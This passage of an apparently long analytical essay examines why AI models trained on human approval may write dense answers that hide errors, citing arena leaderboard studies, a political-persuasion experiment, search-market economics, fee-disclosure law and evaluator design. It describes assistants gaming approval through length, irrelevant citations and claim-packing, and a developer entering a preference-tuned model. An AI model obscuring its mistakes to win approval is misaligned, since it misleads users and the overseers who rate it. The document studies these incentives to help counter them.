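People disliked it when Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers without adding anything useful, but longer answers tend to win on public websites where people vote between two models' answers. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a length effect of 0.141 in a Bradley–Terry model. The corresponding figures are 0.25 for the general-purpose Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, where the models can search the web. Longer answers probably win on these sites because they usually contain more information, so a preference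 for them is not in itself a preference for obfuscation.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations should make an answer easier to check, but only if they support what it says. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations, even when the sources were irrelevant. The estimated effect on votes was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

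An irrelevant citation adds work for anyone checking the answer, because they have to open the source to discover that it doesn't help. These votes are among the most direct evidence that real users reward something that makes answers harder to check. They show only a correlation, though, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

The result also depends on who is voting. SciArena's users clearly preferred relevant citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations in total, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Length still affected the win rate by 21.4 percentage points in that study. But even careful readers may notice only the faults that are easy to find, such as a mismatched reference list,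 and miss irrelevant sources, which can't be spotted from the page alone.

### Does packing in more claims work?

A long list of factual claims can overwhelm a reader even if every sentence is clear. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults, and checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models made. Participants gave their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

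Of eight strategies, instructing the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, so a participant saw nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

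The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When one model was told to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Once the researchers allowed for how many claims a model made overall, making more false ones did not go with greater persuasion. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of trying to say a lot.

Training produced a weaker version of the same pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, then had the assistant generate at least 12 replies and send the one with the highest score. Among the open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, although they had not trained the reward model to favour dense replies. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

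More claims take longer to check, so the effect on the reader resembles obfuscation. But the study measured changes of opinion, not approval, and either can occur without the other. It also didn't record whether participants tried to check anything. Arguments with more claims may have convinced them simply by giving them more evidence, most of which was true.

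## Would competition among assistants remove the incentive?

A borrower who doubts the page-long loan answer can put the same question to another company's assistant. If that assistant tells her to stay with her bank, the disagreement will alert her to a mistake, just as it would alert a rater comparing two answers. She can also paste the long answer into the second assistant and ask it to look for mistakes. Either check takes a minute or two, and switching assistants permanently is not much harder. If enough people did this, a developer whose assistant hid its errors would lose customers to one whose assistant didn't.

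But she can punish only the errors she finds out about. If both assistants treat the debt as if it stayed at $10,000, they will agree on $600 and she will be more confident than before. If they disagree, she still has to decide which to believe, and the page with the table may look more expert. The rival developer faces the same temptation, because if its assistant wrote more plainly, users would notice more of its mistakes and might conclude that it was less reliable. Competition could even add a motive that a lone assistant wouldn't have. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, only a seller with competitors gains from delaying customers. Similarly, a borrower who has spent 20 minutes on one page about loans may not want to read another.

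### What would make a user leave?

Suppose two assistants are each right half the time, but one writes plainly and the other densely. The user catches errors at the rates in the earlier approval model. In 100 plain answers, she catches 30 errors and misses 20. In 100 dense answers, she rejects 10 as unreadable, catches 9 errors in the rest and misses 36. She therefore has 30 reasons to leave the plain assistant and only 19 to leave the dense one, although they are equally accurate.

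Now suppose she later discovers a share *v* of the errors she missed, and each late discovery counts *w* times as much against the assistant as an error she caught in time. The plain assistant gives her fewer reasons to leave when

30 + 20*vw* < 19 + 36*vw*,

which means when *vw* is above about 0.69. If late discoveries count the same as early ones, she has to discover more than 69% of the errors she missed. If they count double because she has already acted on the advice, 34% is enough. Someone who asks for a computer program may well reach that level, since a faulty program often fails when she uses it. The borrower probably won't, because switching banks does lower her monthly payment.

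If users never discover the errors they missed, an assistant that writes plainly can compete only by being more pleasant to read. Users would have to reward its clarity as they read, before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

A developer that depends on subscriptions has a reason to care about errors that users discover later, which an immediate thumbs-up can't reflect. But a cancelled subscription reduces the developer's income without changing the reward in training. The developer would still have to notice the cancellations, trace them to dense wrong answers and change the training. Tracing them is hard when customers leave without giving a reason.

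The effect of competition also depends on how many people compare assistants and whether their comparisons protect anyone else. In Stahl's model, the buyers who search for free bring prices down for everybody, because a shop charges all its customers the same. An assistant that can tell its users apart, as Williams and colleagues' models could, might write plainly only for people who seem likely to check, and their checking would then protect nobody else.

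### How much do competing sellers reveal?

Two recent economic models consider sellers that compete through what they tell buyers instead of through price. Each seller only wants to be chosen, so these models fit an assistant with free or flat-rate users better than the pricing models do. A buyer must visit a seller to learn how well its product suits her, and the seller decides how much the visit reveals, for instance by choosing what to include in a free trial.

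The extreme cases were already known. If search is free for everyone and there are many sellers, the sellers reveal everything. If every buyer has the same positive search cost, the sellers reveal nothing, which is Diamond's paradox with information in place of price. This happens because a buyer who has learned nothing at one seller expects to learn nothing at the next and takes the first product she finds.

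In *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search*, Hwang and Hwang (2025) studied buyers whose search costs differ and found that sellers tell the truth about poor matches but give all good matches the same message. A buyer who hears that a product is a poor match will keep looking whatever her search cost, so sellers compete for her as if search were free, which favours honesty. The message for good matches is just attractive enough to stop even buyers with the lowest search costs from looking further.

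Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 points to a buyer, and buyers' search costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 points. With a very large number of sellers, the most informative outcome is that each seller reveals its product's value if it is below 80 and otherwise says only "80 or more". Buyers stop at the first product in that group, which is worth 90 on average. If sellers had revealed everything, a buyer with no search cost could have found a product worth nearly 100. More sellers would not help her, but lower search costs would. If the highest search cost were half a point, sellers would reveal every value up to 90. Less informative outcomes are also possible, including one in which sellers reveal nothing.

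Boleslavsky and Krasteva (2026), in *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, reach a more pessimistic result with two kinds of buyer. Selective buyers have no search cost and visit every seller, while casual buyers all have the same search cost per visit. A seller wants to disguise a product that would narrowly fail to persuade a casual buyer to stop searching, so it describes such products in the same way as somewhat better ones. It then loses some selective buyers who would have chosen the better products if they had known how good they were.

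Selective buyers gain from additional sellers, but casual buyers can lose. When there are only a few sellers, a casual buyer who leaves may well come back, so a seller has less reason to disguise anything. When there are many, she probably won't return, so sellers hide everything that might make her leave, and she takes the first product she sees. If each visit takes 2 points off her total, she ends up with 50 − 2 = 48 points on average, whereas a buyer with the same deduction in Hwang and Hwang's market ends up with 80.

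In large markets, sellers in Hwang and Hwang's model also obscure good news, while those in Boleslavsky and Krasteva's obscure bad news. The second pattern is closer to an assistant that writes clearly when its answer is strong and densely when it is weak. Which model fits better depends on how willingness to check varies among users. Boleslavsky and Krasteva's seems to fit better if a few experts check everything and most people would rather not check at all.

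Neither model is strictly about obfuscation, since sellers withhold information instead of complicating it and buyers interpret every message correctly. The products also suit some buyers better than others, while the loan question has the same right answer for every reader. The models do show that adding competitors may never produce full disclosure, even when buyers are perfectly rational. Boleslavsky and Krasteva cite earlier work by Au and Whitmeyer in which competition does produce full disclosure. In that work, sellers publicly commit to how much they will reveal, and buyers use this to decide whom to visit first. For the same to happen with assistants, users would need some way to learn, before asking, which ones give clear answers.

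### Leaderboards as comparison sites

The closest thing to a comparison site for assistants is a public leaderboard based on votes. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how people vote. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side. The site hides the models' names until she has voted, so reputation can't sway her. She can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking.

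Pricewatch ranked retailers by price, which its users wanted to know, whereas Arena ranks models by approval, which obfuscation would distort. The votes still contain information about quality. In a check of 100 votes for *Search Arena*, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random choices.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 128,317 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what voters reward. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. All else equal, an average voter would choose an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, but one scoring 10 over one scoring 7 in only 57%.

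An answer that was one standard deviation longer won 60% of comparisons. By these estimates, a long answer scoring 7 would narrowly beat a perfect answer of ordinary length. Accuracy also mattered less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. Voters slightly preferred text that was easier to read, so they weren't rewarding difficulty itself. They may also care more about small errors than these results suggest, because the AI judge's middling scores often differed from a second judge's.

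Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that picked the best of ten models' answers for each user's tastes. Users would prefer its choice to the best single model's answer 65% of the time, but the models it picked averaged 63 points on benchmarks instead of 70. Competition that matches people with answers they like can therefore raise approval while sending them to less capable models.

### Adjusting the votes for style

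LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, introduced a correction for style in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γ*d*))

where *d* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a *d* of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. The votes determine γ, the advantage of being longer, together with the models' scores. A model that wins mostly when its answers are longer than its rivals' then gets a lower score. The method treats headings, bold text and lists in the same way.

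Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that also corrects for the time an answer takes to load.

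Correcting for style can greatly change a model's rank. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. On the live site in July 2026, the style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In the paper's own analysis of about 127,000 votes, correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

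Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the corrected ranking shows the models' real quality by comparing the corrected and uncorrected rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capability, compared with 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after correcting for everything. The difference between the uncorrected and formatting-corrected rankings was well within the range of chance, so the data don't show that correcting for formatting helps. Better models may write longer and better-organised answers, in which case the correction removes part of a real difference in quality.

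The length correction removes one easy reward for obfuscation, since padding no longer improves a model's rank. But it doesn't distinguish a long answer that shows its working from one that hides a mistake, and it wouldn't penalize a short answer full of jargon. None of these leaderboards measures how often voters can find an error when asked to look for one.

### Private tests and paying customers

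Developers can also use a leaderboard to choose which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above their true level on average.

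Singh and colleagues also found that access to votes and prompts was very uneven. Several of them worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the site. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. The data are valuable for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

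LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It argues that any substantial rise in score must come from a better model, and that private testing helps developers find their best one. More votes after release should correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters like the model's style. A developer that picks the most popular of 27 versions is selecting partly for that style. Meta went further with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

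Arena, which took its present name in January 2026, began selling evaluations to companies in September 2025. Its customers include AI developers, so the developers it ranks are also potential customers. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in June 2026 that revenue had passed $100 million a year and that the site had collected 82 million votes. The company has also started to measure things that votes miss, such as how often models finish long tasks and how often they make things up while doing them. When it tested more than 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises, the share of responses that clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91%. Years of competition for votes had evidently not led every model to object to such questions.

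### When the reader is another AI

A user can also leave the reading to an assistant, which in principle should end obfuscation. If the assistant always works out the true cost of every offer and picks the best, a complicated description can't win a seller extra sales, so sellers will keep descriptions simple if complicated ones cost even slightly more to write.

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, proved a version of that result and then tested what happens when the AI buyer can make mistakes. Two sellers offered subscriptions with monthly charges, usage allowances, credits and set-up fees. Each seller could add 0, 4 or 8 units to its monthly price, and could state its terms directly, reorder the clauses, or quote some amounts per year or per 100 units so that the buyer had to convert them. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, chose one of the offers or declined both. Ning ran all 81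 combinations of the sellers' choices in 48 scenarios.

The buyer either read the contracts with a shorter or longer limit on its reasoning, wrote formulas for a calculator that then picked the better offer, or received the correct totals and made the choice itself. Ning first measured consumer surplus, the value of the service minus what the buyer paid, with every combination of offers equally common. Ning then calculated the lowest surplus that could result if sellers chose the offers most profitable against that buyer.

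| How the AI buyer worked | Share of choices that were best | Surplus, all offers equally common | Lowest surplus once sellers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the contracts, short reasoning | 33% | −2.4 | −31.0 |
| Read the contracts, longer reasoning | 58% | 15.3 | −1.1 |
| Wrote formulas for a calculator | 84% | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| Received the correct totals | 69% | 26.9 | 53.1 |

The calculator made the buyer more accurate than the correct totals did, but left it worse off once sellers responded because of where the remaining mistakes fell. The calculator never got a sum wrong, but the model sometimes gave it an incomplete formula. In one scenario with reordered clauses, the true costs were 166.8 and 288, but the model's formulas gave 129 and 162. The model chose an offer with a surplus of 60 instead of one with 121.2.

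Such mistakes made complexity profitable. Against a competitor that added a markup of 4 units and reordered its clauses, a seller with the same markup earned 17.7 if it stated its terms directly and 28.2 if it reordered them too. When the buyer had the correct totals, a seller's best response to that competitor was to add no markup and state its terms directly.

Ning calculated the sellers' choices, and no company adjusted a real price. The result is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Ning fixed the sellers' strategies using 32 scenarios and tested them on the other 16, the correct totals kept an advantage of 25.5 units, with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 42.1. When Ning recalculated the sellers' best choices on resampled scenarios, the difference ranged from −13.3 to 33.8. The buyer also got the correct totals for free, but in a real market somebody would have to produce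 them.

Wording, as well as arithmetic, can mislead an AI buyer. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of wording in 113,472 trials with seven models. They showed a model two products matched on price, ratings and specifications, added one sentence to the description of one product, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, calling a pair of headphones a best-seller "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" offset an increase of 19.8%, while "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%.

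These sentences persuade without making anything harder to understand, and some contain real information. Another comparison is closer to obfuscation because it changed only the wording, not the facts. GPT-4o would accept a price 22.3% higher for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for one that 1 out of 10 buyers return. Writing a percentage as a fraction made no difference. An AI reader may therefore be swayed by a change of emphasis even when it is unaffected by a change of units that would slow a person down.

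The effect also varied between models. The best-seller claim offset a price difference of only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet, while Nova Micro chose the product with the claim even at more than double the price, mostly because price had little effect on its choices. Each result is based on six pairs of products in a simple two-way choice, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may resist these particular sentences, but a seller can test new sentences on them cheaply.

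### Does cheap checking reduce obfuscation or invite more?

Faster price search on Pricewatch led retailers to invent new obstacles, and in Ellison and Wolitzky's model sellers completely offset easier search by obfuscating more. The same could happen with machine checking, depending on what is difficult for the checker.

Suppose an assistant is right half the time, and that plain answers get 70% approval and dense ones 81%. The user then asks a second AI to check each answer she would otherwise approve. This checker never objects to a right answer, and it catches 80% of the wrong ones it sees, however they are written. Approval falls to 54% for plain answers and 52% for dense ones. Dense answers lose their advantage in approval once the checker catches about 69% of the errors the user misses.

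But a checker may also find dense answers harder to check. If it catches 90% of the remaining errors in plain answers and 50% in dense ones, plain answers get 52% approval and dense ones 63%. That 11-point gap is the same as without the checker. If it catches only 20% of the errors in dense answers, the gap doubles to about 22 points. Such a checker would reduce the number of errors people accept but strengthen the incentive to write densely.

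Using an AI to summarise dense answers could have a similar effect. The user would no longer reject 10% of them as unreadable, so if the summaries repeated the errors without exposing them, approval of dense answers would rise from 81% to 90%.

The borrower therefore gets a more independent check if she gives the second assistant only the balance, the two interest rates, the fee and the three years. It then has to work out the saving itself, and the style of the first answer can't affect the result. If she instead gives it the page-long answer and asks whether the reasoning is sound, the table and the jargon can mislead it as they misled her.

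## Which disclosure rules reduce obfuscation?

When competition doesn't make sellers explain their offers clearly, a regulator can require them to disclose a fact, to disclose it in a fixed format, or to show one all-in figure. It can also have an outsider measure what buyers get and publish the result. The table applies each kind of rule to the borrower comparing loans.

| Rule | What it would mean for her loan | What it spares her | What it leaves |
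|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose a fact | The bank states its upfront fee in the contract | Not being able to learn the fee at all | Finding the fee and working out the total |
| Fixed format | Every bank lists its rate, fee and term in the same order and units | Converting one bank's terms into another's | The calculation, and any charge the form omits |
| One all-in figure | Every bank shows the total she would repay | The calculation | Any charge that the total leaves out |
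| Outside measurement | A regulator publishes what each bank's customers really paid | Relying on the bank's own figures | Whatever the regulator doesn't measure |

A duty to disclose facts would barely affect most of the obfuscation in the economic research, because buyers already had the facts. Buyers of Jayanne 4 could read its whole formula, and laboratory buyers shown 16 sub-prices could see every one. A fixed format does more, provided sellers cannot opt out of it. When Deversi and colleagues required exact messages but still allowed silence, more senders said nothing.

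Sellers can also adapt to the format, especially when a combined figure doesn't weight fees by what buyers pay. Gu and Wenzel (2020), in *Curbing Obfuscation*, describe how the Mexican government combined private pension funds' fees into a single published index. Savers became much more responsive to the index, and the funds raised the fees that counted least towards it. Suppose an index gives one fee a weight of 80% and another 20%, although a one-peso rise in either costs savers the same. A fund that cuts the first by one peso and raises the second by three will lower its index by 0.2 and take two pesos more from each saver.

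### Early and late fees on StubHub

It can matter when buyers see the full price, even if they all see it before paying. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on StubHub, a ticket resale website. Since January 2014, StubHub had included all fees in the first price that visitors saw. In late August 2015, it showed a random half of its US visitors only the seller's price until checkout, where it added a fee of about 15% and any delivery charge. Several million people visited the site during the experiment.

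Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy something, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, because they chose more expensive tickets and were more likely to sit in the front rows. The late fee put many of them off at the final step, where only 18.5% completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of visitors who had known the full price all along. But so many more people had picked out a ticket by then that StubHub still sold more. Visitors in the late-fee group also went back to look at other tickets more often, which suggests that they found prices harder to compare.

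Experience with the site gave people only limited protection. Showing the fee late still raised spending by 15% among those who had visited at least ten times before. Buyers who had been shown the fee late were about 3% less likely than other buyers to stop using StubHub over the next year. This doesn't show that they were content with the fee, because they had also learned that StubHub delivered its tickets. But a company that tracked only customer departures would have seen no problem.

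After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. A ticket site that shows the full price while its competitors don't will look about 15% more expensive relative to them than it really is, like the straightforward retailer on Pricewatch. A rule that applies to every site removes that disadvantage.

### The all-in price becomes law

The United States now has such a rule, the Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised in December 2024 and which took effect on 12 May 2025. A business that advertises a price must show the total, including all mandatory fees, more prominently than any other price information. The rule covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging (Arnold & Porter, *FTC Prioritizes Hidden Fees in Housing Rental Markets*, 2026), so restaurant delivery apps, for example, can still add fees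 at the checkout.

Large hotel companies seem to have complied. Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer organisation, spot-checked the five largest in the country and found that all of them showed total prices. StubHub was slower to comply, according to the FTC. The agency accused it of advertising incomplete prices in mid-May 2025, including for National Football League games in the days before the league announced its schedule on 14 May. The first two price displays on the site often left out mandatory fees. The third listed several fees but didn't add them up, much like the answer that gives the borrower 72 monthly payments and no total. In April 2026 StubHub agreed to pay $10 million, without admitting or denying the charges. Hypebot's *StubHub to refund $10M after FTC deceptive pricing charges* quotes a statement in which the company strongly disagreed with the FTC's view and said that it had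 "long supported all-in pricing".

The published estimates of the rule's benefits are still forecasts, and they don't measure what happened to prices. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) expected the rule to save Americans more than 50 million hours a year and $11 billion over a decade. In *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions*, Mahoney projected that a similar rule for New York City hotels would save $46 million to $67 million in 2026 from shorter searches alone.

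Better evidence on prices comes from Europe. In January 2019, after pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices that users in the European Union saw in search results. *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2026) followed Airbnb listings in London before and after the change. Hosts with many EU guests reduced their cleaning fees by about 65 pence compared with other hosts, or 1% to 1.5% of the average fee.

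Other hosts raised their prices. Some listings looked cheaper relative to their neighbours once fees were included, and the quarter that gained most from this raised their nightly prices by 6% to 7% more than the rest. Tran and colleagues think these hosts, who were mostly not professionals, had been comparing only nightly prices and now learned their competitors' full prices. They found no such rise in New York, where Airbnb still showed fees late. Showing all-in prices can therefore make stays easier to compare without making all of them cheaper.

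### Should a regulator help buyers or restrain sellers?

A regulator can deter obfuscation by banning or fining it, or it can help consumers see through it. Gu and Wenzel compare the two approaches in a model where buyers refuse any offer they don't understand. Obfuscation drives customers to the seller's rival in this model, but it can still be profitable because a rival that is sure of those customers competes less hard for everyone else, as in Wilson's model of the slow seller.

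Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and 100 buyers would each pay up to $100 for it. One seller is clear. The other can obfuscate a little for $100, so that 20 buyers cannot understand its offer, or a lot for $400, so that 25 cannot. If the second seller obfuscates a little, the clear seller can always earn $2,000 by charging those 20 buyers $100 each. The clear seller will therefore never charge less than $20, since it would earn less than $2,000 even if all 100 buyers bought from it. The obfuscating seller can then charge just under $20, sell to the other 80 buyers and earn about $1,600, or $1,500 after its costs. By the same reasoning, it would earn about $1,475 after costs if it obfuscated a lot, so it obfuscates only a little. If it were clear too, competition would push both prices down to zero.

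Now suppose a consumer agency publishes a guide. With the guide, a little obfuscation confuses 6 buyers instead of 20, and a lot confuses 24 instead of 25. The seller now earns $464 with a little obfuscation and $1,424 with a lot, so it switches to a lot. Although the guide helps buyers understand any given offer, it leaves them worse off, because the number of confused buyers rises from 20 to 24 and the average price buyers pay rises from $36 to about $42.

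If the regulator also made each level of obfuscation five times as expensive, a lot of obfuscation would cost the seller $2,000 and no longer be worth it. The seller would go back to a little obfuscation, which confuses only 6 buyers with the guide in place, and the average price would fall to about $12. Without the guide, the same penalty would have left 20 buyers confused.

In Gu and Wenzel's full model, where sellers can choose any amount of obfuscation, raising its cost never increases it. Helping consumers can backfire when it makes additional obfuscation much more effective, which might happen if people take less care because they feel protected. *The Consumer Protection Paradox*, a legal article that Public Citizen's blog summarises, similarly argues that regulation can reduce the returns to paying attention. Gu and Wenzel know of no systematic evidence on how often this happens in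 financial markets. In the ordinary case, sellers respond to such help by obfuscating more, but consumers still gain. *Putting on a tight leash and levelling playing field* (Gu and Wenzel, 2015) reports the same result in a laboratory market, where limiting the effect of obfuscation led the less prominent sellers to obfuscate more but still left buyers better off.

Restraining sellers also makes those who keep obfuscating spend more to do it, so society as a whole can lose even when consumers gain.

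For assistants, reducing the reward for needlessly dense answers is a seller-side measure. An AI checker is a reader-side measure, and it has the same weakness as the guide if it catches errors much better in plain answers than in dense ones. The comparison isn't exact, since Gu and Wenzel's buyers reject whatever they can't follow. An assistant has a more direct reason to obfuscate if readers, by default, approve answers they can't follow.

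### What the law asks of assistants

The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and disclose deepfakes. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices.

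These transparency duties concern where an answer comes from. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) says their purpose is to help people recognise AI and AI-made content. The European Commission's guidelines ask for clarity in the notice rather than the answer. According to a summary by TrustArc, a privacy software company, disclosures must be clear, accessible, timely and understandable. The page-long loan answer would comply with Article 50 if a plain label told the borrower that an AI had written it.

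Three American state laws cover developers' safety plans and incidents but not the readability of AI answers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

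Developers' own policies address obfuscation more directly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for clear, direct answers that express uncertainty where it matters. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) calls for well-calibrated confidence and rules out misleading people through selective emphasis or technically true statements. These rules would cover a good deal of obfuscation, but the documents describe developers' aims, and users can't tell from them how often people miss a model's mistakes.

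### A standard disclosure for answers

A regulator or developer could go further and require every factual answer to begin with a short form stating the main claim, its source, the assistant's confidence in it, and what would disprove it. The next table shows the form filled in twice for the mistaken advice to switch banks.

| Part of the form | An entry that helps the borrower | An entry that only meets the requirement |
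|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Switch: you will save $100 over three years, after the fee | Switching is favourable on an interest-differential basis |
| Source | The monthly payments that the two banks quoted | A genuine article about how loans work |
| Confidence | 70%, because the interest saving is a rough estimate | High |
| What would show it wrong | The new payments plus the fee add up to more than the old payments | A material change in market conditions |

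The helpful version would expose the mistake within a minute or so. Thirty-six payments of about $313 total $11,281, while thirty-six of about $304 plus the $500 fee total $11,452, so switching would cost her $171 more. The last line of the form helps most because it replaces a page of reasoning with one comparison that she can make herself.

Little in the other version could be called false. A stricter rule could require a figure in the main claim and a percentage for confidence, but each requirement would fix only its own line. Training would still favour whatever vagueness the rest of the form allowed, much as the Mexican pension funds moved their charges to the fees with the least weight. The source line is especially easy to fill, since voters in *Search Arena* rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones.

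One wrong answer doesn't disprove an assistant's claim of 90% confidence, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. To check the figure, somebody would have to collect hundreds of answers marked 90% and count how many were right. Without such a count, approval training would probably push the figure upwards, since the reward models Fein and colleagues tested scored confident answers higher than hedged ones.

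An all-in ticket price is also easier to verify than an answer in this form, because the FTC can compare the advertised total with the amount charged at checkout. When the main claim comes first, the borrower doesn't have to search for it, but she still has to find out whether it is true. If a tidy form reassured her enough that she stopped checking, it could do the same harm as the consumer guide in the example.

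### What an outside audit would add

An auditor could measure the outcome directly by asking an assistant questions with known answers, giving people a realistic amount of time to judge the responses, and publishing their false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accept. An assistant could fill in every line of the disclosure form and still do badly on this test, since vague entries would not help people find errors. The auditor would also need to publish how many right answers people rejected, or an assistant could improve its rate by making everything look doubtful.

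A false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, is misleading without the error rate beside it. Suppose people accept 70% of one assistant's wrong answers and 40% of another's, but the first is wrong 10% of the time and the second 40%. Out of every 100 answers, users will accept 7 wrong ones from the first assistant and 16 from the second. The first assistant is safer to use, even though its errors are harder to spot. Comparing false positive rates is fairer on questions that both assistants got wrong.

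Accurate assistants also take more work to audit. If people accept about 40% of wrong answers, an auditor needs people to judge roughly 400 different wrong answers to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. To produce that many wrong answers, an assistant must answer about 4,000 questions if it is wrong 10% of the time, and 40,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

Publication could still change what developers compete on. Before choosing an assistant, people could use its published false positive rate to judge how easy its errors are to spot. The rate would work much like the public commitments in Au and Whitmeyer's work. It would cover only questions whose answers the auditor can establish, so it would be more informative about loan arithmetic than about whether to take out a loan.

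## How can evaluation be designed so that clear answers score best?

An outside audit can reveal how often people miss an assistant's errors, but to change what training rewards, developers have to change how evaluators judge answers. In the approval model, dense writing scored higher because evaluators missed most dense errors, seldom rejected an answer as unreadable, and rated answers before anyone had acted on the advice. Developers can try to help evaluators catch a larger share of errors, get them to mark answers down more for needless difficulty, or delay the rating until they know the result.

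### Better-informed evaluators

If the assistant in that model is right half the time and evaluators catch 60% of the errors in plain answers, dense answers lose their advantage once evaluators catch about 44% of the errors in them, up from 20%. If the help evaluators get also raises their catch rate for plain answers to 80%, their rate for dense answers has to reach about 67%. Help that worked only on plain answers, like the AI checker that struggled with dense ones, would increase the advantage of dense answers.

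The most basic way to help evaluators is to give them the source material, as the repaired story experiment showed. A person judging the loan answer would need both banks' figures, a calculator and more than three minutes.

The form of the help also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI answers. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed them only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. So someone rating the loan answer would probably judge it better with two columns of monthly payments than with a paragraph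 explaining why the advice is sound.

An adviser can also obscure the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which one adviser argues for an answer and a less informed judge asks questions. Judges were less accurate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time than when two sides argued. In the experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence from view.

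### AI critics

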